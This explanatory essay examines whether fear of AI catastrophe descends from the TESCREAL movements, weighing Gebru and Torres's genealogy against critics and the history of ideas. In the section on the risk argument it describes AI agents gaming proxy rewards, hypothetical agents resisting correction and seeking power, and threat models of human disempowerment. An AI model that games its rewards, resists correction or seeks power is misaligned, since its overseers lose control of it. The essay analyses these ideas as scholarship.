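# Does concern about AI catastrophe descend from the "TESCREAL" ideologies?

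## The seven ideologies and what counts as descent

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres brought it into use in 2023. They argue that the seven movements grew out of one another and ultimately out of eugenics. They also argue that together the movements explain both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the fear that it will destroy humanity. Critics reply that the label groups people with incompatible beliefs and leaves out much of the history of AI.

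Torres proposed the acronym to avoid reciting seven long names in every paragraph, as they explain in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres and Gebru published their academic paper on it in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. "AI risk concern" here means the belief that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

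### The seven movements

Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. Torres and their critics agree on this definition. Ozy Brennan, who thinks the acronym explains very little, gives almost the same one in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, and mentions indefinitely long lives, extraordinary mathematical talent and new senses such as echolocation. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, about thirty years before anyone organised around it. Torres considers transhumanism central to the bundle and the next three ideologies in the acronym variations on it.

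Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow built it around "extropy", an imagined opposite of entropy that meant unlimited growth in intelligence and order, and their version was strongly libertarian. They started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s; the institute closed in 2006. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the *First Monday* paper, wrongly dates the institute to 1988. The Extropians' email list matters more than the magazine or the institute, because two later writers on AI risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to that circle.

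Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", a point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to follow. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the term "Singularitarian" in 1991. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000. Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045.

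Modern cosmism is the most extravagant of the seven and has by far the fewest texts. Its source is *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who foresees people merging with machines, uploading their minds and re-engineering space and time. The word "modern" distinguishes it from nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism.

Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, the website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, not the philosophy of Descartes. Members of the community try to reason better by studying probability theory and their own biases, and many of them came to think that AI is the most important problem there is.

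Effective altruism is the effort to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then to do it. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes one of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, defining it as a research field plus a social movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford in 2011 around MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, and first focused on global poverty.

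In the same source, MacAskill describes longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is one of the main moral tasks people now face. Its central academic text is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Torres traces the movement to effective altruists who made calculations about future populations in the early 2010s. Those calculations go back to Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste."

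Most of the dates in this timeline come from Globaia.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Francis Galton coins the word "eugenics" |
| 1957 | Huxley popularises the word "transhumanism" |
| 1988 | More and Morrow launch *Extropy* |
| 1991 | Mark Plus coins "Singularitarian" |
| 1998 | Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
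| 2003 | Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste" |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2010 | Goertzel publishes *A Cosmist Manifesto*; DeepMind starts up |
| 2011 | The Centre for Effective Altruism forms |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts up |
| 2019 | Greaves and MacAskill publish *The Case for Strong Longtermism* |
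| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 2023 | Gebru and Torres introduce "TESCREAL" |

The letters do not quite run in order of age. Goertzel's manifesto appeared a year after LessWrong, though the C stands before the R.

### The argument for AI risk

People worry about AI for many reasons, but the core risk argument has four premises.

- P1: People can build machines more capable than themselves.
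- P2: The goals of such machines may differ from ours.
- P3: For most goals, such a machine would gain by resisting correction and acquiring power.
- P4: The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Philosophers have produced more detailed versions of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from a leading one by Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and this will scale up until humanity has no power left, which will be an existential catastrophe. The premise about incentives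 has no counterpart in P1 to P4, and it is the one that Gebru and Torres's work bears on most directly. If an ideology is pushing companies to build AGI, that is a reason to expect somebody to build it, which makes Carlsmith's argument slightly stronger.

Some of the support for P2 comes from small experiments. Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they reward a stand-in for it. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. In a setting full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Nobody had intended either goal. But these were very simple systems, as Thorstad points out, and neither learned a goal that resembled a desire to rule.

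P3, usually called the instrumental convergence thesis, is the most philosophical premise. In Bostrom's standard statement from 2012, some intermediate aims would help an agent reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, more computers would help both a machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess, and neither can reach its goal if someone switches it off.

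Thorstad thinks Bostrom's sentence makes an unstated jump from the claim that power would be useful for most goals to the stronger claim that most agents would therefore pursue it. The second claim is stronger because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The argument requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. P3 as worded is only the weakest of these three claims, and Thorstad concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems offered so far justify the step from it to P4.

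The logical point seems right, and anyone defending the argument needs to answer it. Thorstad's evidence that capable systems will understand us well enough to avoid the worst is weaker. Part of it is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. Asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, the model declined. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what a more capable agent will do with a real task and real access.

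P1 to P4 contain nothing about posthumans, space colonies or heredity. One possible objection to the argument even sounds transhumanist. Thorstad lists it among the objections to Carlsmith's last premise, and it holds that a future without humanity might not be a catastrophe, since our posthuman replacements could be wiser and more numerous than we are. Torres would still object that the vocabulary is loaded. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and on Torres's reading it covers any event that would stop us from reaching a posthuman utopia. That may well be a fair complaint about the term, but P4 doesn't need it, because being dead or permanently powerless is bad on almost anyone's definition.

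Longtermism does enter with a further premise, the priority claim.

- P5: Reducing this risk outranks other causes, because so many future lives depend on it.

P5 rests on an expected-value calculation. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. Suppose a project lowers the chance of losing that future by one part in 10^40, an amount far too small to measure. The expected gain is 10^58 × 10^-40 = 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. The 1.3 billion people whom Truthdig counts in multidimensional poverty barely affect the result, which is what Torres finds dangerous about this reasoning. But a person can accept P1 to P4 and think P5 absurd, because eight billion living people are reason enough to care whether a machine might kill them. So evidence about the history of P5 is not automatically evidence about the history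 of concern about AI catastrophe.

### Three claims that travel together

"TESCREAL is behind all this" can mean at least three things.

The race claim, the main subject of the *First Monday* paper, is that the bundle drives the effort to build AGI. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, raises the question of why people in the field treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, opens with much the same question. The claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the money; Globaia's digest grants that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies. The claim also varies in strength. In 2023 Torres called the bundle "a central reason" for the race and also credited the profit motive. By November 2026 Torres's position was that every major company in the race emerged directly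 from the movement, and that profit became a significant factor only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

The concern claim is that concern about AI risk descends from the TESCREAL bundle. Torres also makes this claim, mostly outside the academic paper. In the Truthdig article, Torres argues that people who expect doom and people who want to develop AI faster share one utopian picture of the future, and that longtermism is a major reason the first group is so frightened.

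Gebru and Torres claim that the bundle itself descends from eugenics, which they divide into two waves. First-wave eugenics is the movement Galton began, which sought to control who had children, in the worst cases by forced sterilisation. Second-wave eugenics is the later programme of improving people by genetic and other technology, usually through personal choice. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres adds Russian Cosmism as another root of the bundle.

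Any of the three could be true without the others. Transhumanists might have founded every AI company while the fear of AI came from other people, such as computer scientists thinking about their own machines. Or transhumanists might have originated the fear, even if Galton had little influence on transhumanism.

The argument that concern about AI risk comes from eugenics depends on two claims, that the concern came from transhumanism and that transhumanism came from eugenics. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent. Even if both are true, the concern may not come from eugenics, because different ideas may have been passed on at each step. Transhumanists might have taken a hope of improving the species from eugenics, if they took anything, while worried researchers might have taken a forecast about computers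 from transhumanists.

### When does one idea descend from another?

Historians of ideas have been arguing about influence for a long time, and some of them are very suspicious of it. Quentin Skinner set out a demanding standard in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). The Finnish scholar Markku Hyrkkänen later took it up against colleagues who explained every thinker by listing earlier ones. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa* (roughly, "influence analysis and its alternatives"), restates Skinner's conditions for saying that B took an idea from A:

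1. The two doctrines are genuinely alike.
2. B did not get the idea from anyone other than A.
3. The likeness is no accident, which means ruling out that B reached the idea independently.

Hyrkkänen adds the obvious one, that A must have stated the idea before B did.

The example in Hyrkkänen's article is Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who began as a respected Marxist and became the leading "revisionist", arguing that socialism would come through reform rather than revolution. Bernstein moved to London in 1888 and immediately began attending lectures at the Fabian Society, a club of English socialists who already believed in gradual reform. Friedrich Engels, who also lived in London, worried about the company his friend was keeping. By the late 1890s Bernstein's politics looked much like the Fabians'. The Fabians took credit for the change, Bernstein's enemies blamed them for it, and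 most later scholars agreed that they had caused it.

The claim that Bernstein got his revisionism from the Fabians fails the second condition, even though the Fabians came first and their contact with him is on record. Their doctrines are also alike, at least on a generous reading. But Bo Gustafsson, one of the scholars who credited the Fabians, had also shown that reformist socialists were everywhere in Europe by then, so Bernstein could have learned from many other people. The claim may also fail the third condition, because Bernstein and the Fabians were looking at the same problems in the same industrialising countries and could have reached the same answer separately. Herbert Frei, who also credited the Fabians, conceded that Bernstein might have become a revisionist without ever meeting them.

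Bernstein denied the debt. Scholars discounted his denial because admitting to English influence would have been politically ruinous in the German party. Hyrkkänen quotes Skinner's remark that there seems to be no way of turning testimony about intellectual relationships into evidence about them. The same problem applies to testimony on both sides of the TESCREAL debate. An effective altruist's denial that eugenics played any part does not settle the matter, and neither does Torres's account of a decade inside the movement, although dated emails and published texts can support a witness in a way that memory cannot.

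Hyrkkänen concludes that proving influence is practically impossible and that historians should ask instead what question an idea was meant to answer. That goes too far for most purposes, since nobody doubts that Bernstein got much of his early Marxism from Marx. A usable test would still require real similarity between the ideas, but other sources and coincidence would only have to be unlikely. It should also require a citation, letter or other record that the idea passed from one person to another. Descent, then, is documented influence without which people would probably not have come to hold the later idea.

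Much of what people call descent is a looser connection. A movement is an ancestor of an idea if it originated the idea or some essential part of it. It is a carrier if it spread or funded an idea that it had not originated. Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. That money helped spread whatever the institute was teaching, but it isn't evidence of who originated those ideas. Fellow members are people who simply belong to the same social circles. The Truthdig article defines a "TESCREAList" in one place as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and in another as anyone with a link to more than one of its parts. Under the looser definition, two people can both be TESCREALists without having learned anything from each other.

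Carriers can still be a large part of why a particular person accepts the argument. If effective altruists paid for the course on which a student first met P3, the student's belief in it is partly due to them, even if P3 did not originate with them. Where the argument came from and how a particular person came to accept it therefore need separate evidence. Dates alone can sometimes rule out a proposed origin. A version of P1 to P4 in print before 1988 did not come from the Extropians, and one in print before 2011 did not come from organised effective altruism, however much either group later did to make it famous.

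## Gebru and Torres's case for a common ancestry

Gebru started the collaboration behind the *First Monday* paper in late 2022, and she and Torres came to it with different backgrounds. Gebru had spent years documenting the harm done by AI systems already in use. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that face-analysis software made more mistakes on some groups than on others. Google later fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models, as Silva and Oduro (2026) recount in *Whose Safety?* She then founded DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute. Time describes two lines of work there, one on the tech industry's reliance on badly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, and the other Gebru's own research into the ideological roots of the people trying to build AGI.

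Torres used to write for the other side of this debate. Torres's CV lists a 2009 article on transhumanism and progress, a 2017 book introducing existential risks, and a four-day visit that summer to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A 2018 chapter on superintelligence is subtitled "On Prioritizing the Control Problem at the End of History"; the control problem is how to keep a machine smarter than us under human control. Torres spent the spring of 2019 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and gave a talk there on reasons to make humanity's survival a global priority. In 2021 Torres published "Against Longtermism" in the magazine *Aeon*.

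According to Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres based their paper on the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on its projects and their funders, and other scholars' histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The writings are good evidence of what people like Bostrom and Goertzel believed, and the reporting can establish who funded whom. Neither shows how common the beliefs are among the many thousands of people who build AI. The best test of whether the ideology made a difference would be a comparison with people who pursued AGI without any link to the movement, which none of these sources provides.

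### Why treat seven movements as one?

In Truthdig, Torres compares the seven ideologies to suburban sprawl, in which towns have grown into one another with no visible borders. Torres bases the comparison mostly on the people involved. A later essay answering critics, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, says that the other six ideologies all descend from Extropianism and lists the connections.

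Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement. Torres says effective altruism came out of Yudkowsky's Rationalism. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, to work at the Singularity Institute. Bostrom collaborated with Yudkowsky, and Bostrom's institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nick Beckstead, whom Torres counts alongside Bostrom as a founder of longtermism, was an early effective altruist and active on LessWrong.

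These movements had a lot of contact, but some of it is stronger evidence of common ancestry than the rest. Yudkowsky was an Extropian before he founded LessWrong, and founders usually bring their ideas with them. A shared office is much weaker evidence, since even Bernstein's attendance at the Fabians' lectures was not enough to show where he got his revisionism. Torres's claim that the later movements "emerged out of or were crucially enabled by" Extropianism also allows for a weaker link than ancestry. A movement that only lent another its mailing list or a donor would have helped it without being its ancestor.

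Bostrom is the best example of overlapping membership. Torres describes him as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, wrote about the Singularity, shaped both Rationalism and effective altruism, and co-founded longtermism. That covers every ideology in the acronym except cosmism. But he is very unusual, since many people who gave to a charity because an effective altruist recommended it have no opinion about the Singularity.

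Perhaps for that reason, Torres has tightened the definition. In the later essay, a person counts as a TESCREAList only if they hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. These could be AIs that replace us or radically altered versions of ourselves. (Torres adds that Gebru may see it differently.) The change is sensible, because the label no longer covers someone who only pays for mosquito nets. But it also means that members all believe in a posthuman future by definition, so their agreement on this is no longer a discovery.

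Gebru and Torres also argue that the attitudes of first-wave eugenicists are still pervasive in the bundle. They point to offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, and a preoccupation with IQ. The best-known example is an old email in which Bostrom told the Extropian list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has since apologised, though Torres thinks the apology covered a slur in the email and not the claim. In another example, Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring system for members that subtracted points for an IQ below 120. This material reflects badly on the people involved, but it is weaker as evidence of ancestry, because anybody in the 1990s could pick up such views about race and intelligence from many places besides the eugenics movement.

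Gebru and Torres's remaining argument is that the bundle is influential. Jaiswal lists eight current or former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle and with tens of billions of dollars of support for it. According to Mindplex, Torres considers the bundle so dangerous because of its hold over the super-rich. If Gebru and Torres are right about the money, that is a good reason to study these movements, but it doesn't show that the seven are one movement, because rich people could just as easily fund seven separate ones.

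### Utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies share, above all, a story about the future. In that story, AGI improves itself until it is superintelligent and ends disease and scarcity. Then our descendants, or machines that have taken our place, spread across the universe. If something goes wrong with the AGI's goals, it kills everyone instead. Gebru and Torres compare this story to religious beliefs about the end of the world and call the two outcomes two sides of the same coin.

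In a later essay, Torres illustrates the idea with guests arguing at an imaginary Silicon Valley party. One wants superintelligence to upload everyone's mind to a computer. Another doesn't care whether human beings survive, as long as conscious machines inherit the cosmos. A third, who works in AI safety, wants to halt research until someone learns how to give machines human values, and then to build superintelligence as soon as possible. All of them want a posthuman civilisation to fill the universe, and they disagree only about who should be in it and how quickly to start.

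People in the real debate hold similar positions. The investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, thinks doom is very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Torres places in the middle, asked in 2023 for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky, the best-known "doomer", argued the same year that governments should stop AGI even at the risk of nuclear war. When asked how many deaths would be acceptable, he replied that enough people must survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

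Torres takes that answer as evidence that the fear comes from the hope. In the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres quotes Bostrom's view that existential risks "must be avoided at any cost" and attributes it to the size of the utopia at stake. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, also for Truthdig, Torres warns that some people in the movement had flirted with the idea of assassinating AI researchers.

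This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky, who did talk about the stars, but it fits everyone else who is worried about AI less well. Silva and Oduro quote two other people to show that AI safety has the wrong priorities. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once we are all extinct other issues "cease to even matter." Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that digital intelligence replacing us was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Neither remark mentions space colonies or digital people. The argument about utopia is therefore relevant to P5, the premise about future lives, but barely relevant to P1 to P4.

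### Why profit might not be enough

Gebru and Torres think AGI is a peculiar goal even for a company that wants to make money. Engineers normally begin with a job, such as recognising speech, and test the product against it, but nobody agrees on what job AGI should do. Globaia collects four definitions from people in the field. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions."

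Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything can't be properly tested for safety, because no list of tests could cover all its uses. One of their examples is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other things. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

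Gebru and Torres argue that the people who chose this goal had never been thinking about a product. Pennachin and Goertzel edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Goertzel wanted "transhuman AGI." According to Gebru and Torres, the field had largely given up its grand early promises after repeated disappointments, and transhumanists revived them.

The oddness of aiming for AGI is weaker evidence than Gebru and Torres suggest. A program that can do any office job has far more potential buyers than one that only translates, so a company might aim for generality just to make money. The timing is better evidence. A mass market appeared only after ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022 and gained 100 million users in two months, and DeepMind and OpenAI were both years old by then. Their founders and funders had to wait a long time for customers, so something else must have kept them interested.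 It could have been a vision of posthuman paradise, or the simpler belief that AGI was possible and would be worth a fortune, which investors can hold without being transhumanists.

Torres also claims, in the later essay, that it is "simply not possible" to tell the story of the race without mentioning all seven ideologies. Cosmism is a good test of this claim. It enters the story through Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI after getting it from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. But Goertzel's book on AGI came out in 2007, three years before *A Cosmist Manifesto*. A historian of the race would have to mention Goertzel but could probably leave out the manifesto, unless Goertzel was already acting on its ideas in 2007.

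Gebru and Torres have other objections to the race that don't depend on its ancestry. They argue that it takes resources from people doing useful work. According to its chief technology officer, Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres also say that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products.

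### A longer family tree

In *TESCREAL*, an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, Torres adds Russian Cosmism to the bundle's roots and dates the movement itself to the early 1990s. Nikolai Fedorov, the first of the Russian Cosmists, hoped that science would raise the dead and carry people into space. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres goes back further, to capitalism and to Francis Bacon's programme of mastering nature through science. Torres has not yet published on these earlier roots and recommends them as a subject for a doctoral thesis.

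Each additional source makes it harder to say what the bundle took from eugenics in particular, because Skinner's test requires that the idea could not have come from anyone else. Living forever and settling the stars sound much more like Fedorov's ideas than those of Galton, who hoped to produce a gifted race through "judicious marriages." And if Bacon counts as an ancestor, so do the ideas of nearly every scientist since.

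### How others use the thesis

The acronym caught on quickly. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, called it "a compact intellectual history", and for a while Andreessen described himself as a TESCREAList in his Twitter profile. By March 2026 it had reached religious blogs. A Patheos post quotes Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, using the term for the outlook of Silicon Valley. The blogger gathers that a fear of human extinction ties the seven movements together, whereas Torres thinks the hope of a posthuman future does. The blogger thus mistakes a theory about why people build AGI for one about why people fear it.

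Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, presents the thesis to a political audience. Some of her peers in civil society had told her that the acronym put them off, so she writes about "the AI cult" instead. She pairs it with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement with followers in the tech industry. In her view, politicians and journalists find some of the cult's beliefs too bizarre to discuss, yet accept as settled fact a conclusion she thinks is rooted in those beliefs, that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. She may be right that they avoid discussing these beliefs, but anyone can check a forecast about jobs or the economy against what AI systems actually do, whatever the forecaster believes about uploading minds.

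Maréchal also mentions two of the rival names that Torres lists, the astrophysicist Adam Becker's "ideology of technological salvation" and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset." Both writers describe much the same worldview under a different name, which is decent evidence that it exists but doesn't show where it came from.

Silva and Oduro make the most ambitious use of the genealogy. They argue that AI safety researchers treat racism as outside their subject because of the field's roots. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, drawn from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total to 6.4 per cent. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of the safety papers, compared with 78 per cent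 of ethics papers.

Some of this result comes from how the papers were classified. The models had to put each paper into exactly one class. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research to include work on discrimination, and safety research as work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost always have counted as ethics. They acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision. Eight out of 2,182 is still very low, even for passing mentions.

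The count doesn't show why the gap exists, though. People who study loss of control might ignore race because of what their field inherited from eugenics, or because other researchers, with their own conferences, already study it. Silva and Oduro cite the *First Monday* paper for the first explanation, but its abstract is about the goal of building AGI. To apply the paper to safety research, they would need to show where safety researchers got their ideas.

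### Seven links to test

The TESCREAL genealogy combines at least seven historical claims, and different evidence would count against each of them.

1. Transhumanists took their central ideas from eugenicists such as Julian Huxley. This is wrong if More, Bostrom and the other organisers got the wish to improve the species from somewhere else, or arrived at it themselves.
2. The Extropians and their circle originated the core risk argument. A statement of P1 to P4 in print before 1988 would refute this.
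3. Yudkowsky carried the fear of AI from the Extropians to the Rationalists. His early writings should show him learning it in Extropian company, and not from computer scientists or novelists.
4. Effective altruism grew out of Rationalism, or at least got its concern about AI there. The claim fails if the founders in Oxford started independently and came to AI by another route.
5. Longtermism made people worry about AI. If the leading longtermists were already worried before they did their sums about future lives, then the sums were a later justification.
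6. The founders and first funders of the main AI companies set out to build AGI because of these ideologies. Letters and interviews from before ChatGPT should say so. The claim is weaker if people with no such ties were attempting the same thing.
7. Scientists outside the seven movements who now fear AI got the fear from them. This is false of anyone who reached it through their own research or through an older tradition in computer science.

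## The critics' case and the middle position

Several of the best-known critics of the TESCREAL label belong to the movements it names, and they agree with Gebru and Torres about more than one might expect. Brennan, for example, is a rationalist writer in the San Francisco Bay Area whose 2024 article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Brennan describes going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction. Some of Brennan's friends work at Anthropic, and other people Brennan knows consider the company part of the problem.

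### What Brennan grants and disputes

Brennan thinks the label works best as a guide for outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to stop AI research, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting, the right to criticise rulers and one law for everybody would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

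Brennan's main complaint is that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. Knowing that Americans vote, for example, doesn't tell you how any of them votes. Brennan says plenty of effective altruists accept the arguments about dangerous AI without being transhumanists or wanting to settle space. Torres attributes the fear of AI to the hope of utopia, but that can't explain why people who don't hope for utopia also fear AI.

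Brennan isn't entirely consistent about how much the two sides share. In 2026 they told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI "to be transformative the same way the internet was." Many people in AI safety, by contrast, think it could kill everyone or give us immortal lives in a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy. Someone who expects AI to be like the internet does not expect the future to become very strange very soon. Brennan's earlier description fits Andreessen better, since Andreessen has written that AI could help us cure all diseases and travel between the stars.

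Torres's case that the bundle is dangerous depends heavily on calculations like Bostrom's, in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs billions of present lives. Philosophers call such arguments "Pascal's mugging." According to Brennan, most of them treat it as a paradox to solve, and one paper on the problem is by Teruji Thomas and Nick Beckstead, whom Torres names as a founder of longtermism. Brennan adds that people who have reorganised their lives around AI don't think the danger is remote, and generally expect powerful AI well before 2100. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

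This is a good reply about most people's motives, but the movements do take strange arguments seriously, as Brennan admits. Moral philosophers routinely discuss repugnant cases and then ignore them, as Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found when they studied how ethicists behave. Rationalists and effective altruists sometimes act on their conclusions, and Brennan agrees that this is the danger. Members call refusing to follow an argument any further "getting off the crazy train", and nobody has found a principled way to decide when to do it.

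Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan thinks that figure alone should make a longtermist seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think AI and some other threats are more likely to cause extinction. Brennan concludes that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it." That conclusion is too strong, because a person's philosophy affects how much a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction matters to them compared with, say, malaria. But Brennan is right about why longtermists rank AI above climate change, since extinction from either cause would destroy the same future.

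Towards the end, Brennan discusses Torres's own politics, including their calls to end economic growth and to slow or halt technological innovation, and asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care under those policies. Torres ought to answer that question, but the answer is irrelevant to where anyone's fear of AI came from.

### Is it a conspiracy theory?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh are much harsher. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse the label's supporters of imagining a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom in 2004, so he has a personal stake in how people judge transhumanism. Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. The two were still criticising the acronym in November 2025, on the Bungacast podcast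 episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

A conspiracy normally requires people to coordinate in secret, but Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published writings, conferences and reported donations. Torres comes closest to alleging concealment in an interview with the writer R. U. Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* There Torres says that longtermists know how odd their vision looks and do their best not to mention their real goals in public. Brennan thinks Torres also makes ordinary activities sound sinister, such as raising money, working with governments and advising colleagues on how to talk to journalists.

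One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Hughes and Sennesh of bad faith. The commenter conceded that cosmism was a stretch but thought the other overlaps were obvious in people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter also argued that grouping people loosely and unflatteringly is not a conspiracy theory. That seems right, although Bostrom, at least, is far from typical.

Hughes and Sennesh make a better argument than the one in their title when they say that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing, which the label's supporters ignore. When Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, remembered many transhumanists as ordinary liberals, Torres agreed, but said the term was supposed to capture the movements' techno-utopian vision and "to gesture at the worst aspects of that." Torres also thinks that Hughes, a democratic socialist, had little influence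 compared with Bostrom. If so, researchers studying power in Silicon Valley have good reason to concentrate on Bostrom. But if Gebru and Torres designed the label to pick out the worst of each movement, we learn little about the movements by finding bad things under it.

Hughes and Sennesh also object that the philosophies contradict one another. That is a reason not to call the bundle one ideology, but it is hardly evidence against common ancestry. Protestantism came out of the Catholic Church even though Protestants deny the Pope's authority. Brennan remarked in a Religion News Service article that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran, and Torres said in the same article that doomers and accelerationists are having a family dispute.

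Cosmism is the easiest part of the acronym to challenge. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said on a podcast in December 2024, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." Habryka has an obvious stake in the matter, but he is also a good witness because he has probably met more rationalists than almost anyone. There is at least one cosmist in these circles, Goertzel, who heads Mindplex, the magazine that published Sirius's interview. Brennan suggests dropping the C because the remaining letters can be rearranged to spell REALEST, and the genealogy would lose very little without it.

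### What the story leaves out

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, objects to the history itself. In an email to Religion News Service, Lazar called the thesis "highly polemical" and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Lazar also blamed Gebru and Torres for the shortage of serious academic discussion, saying that they attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres replied that the term is "relatively new" and increasingly used. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be a bit upset about a movement so powerful, dangerous and often racist.

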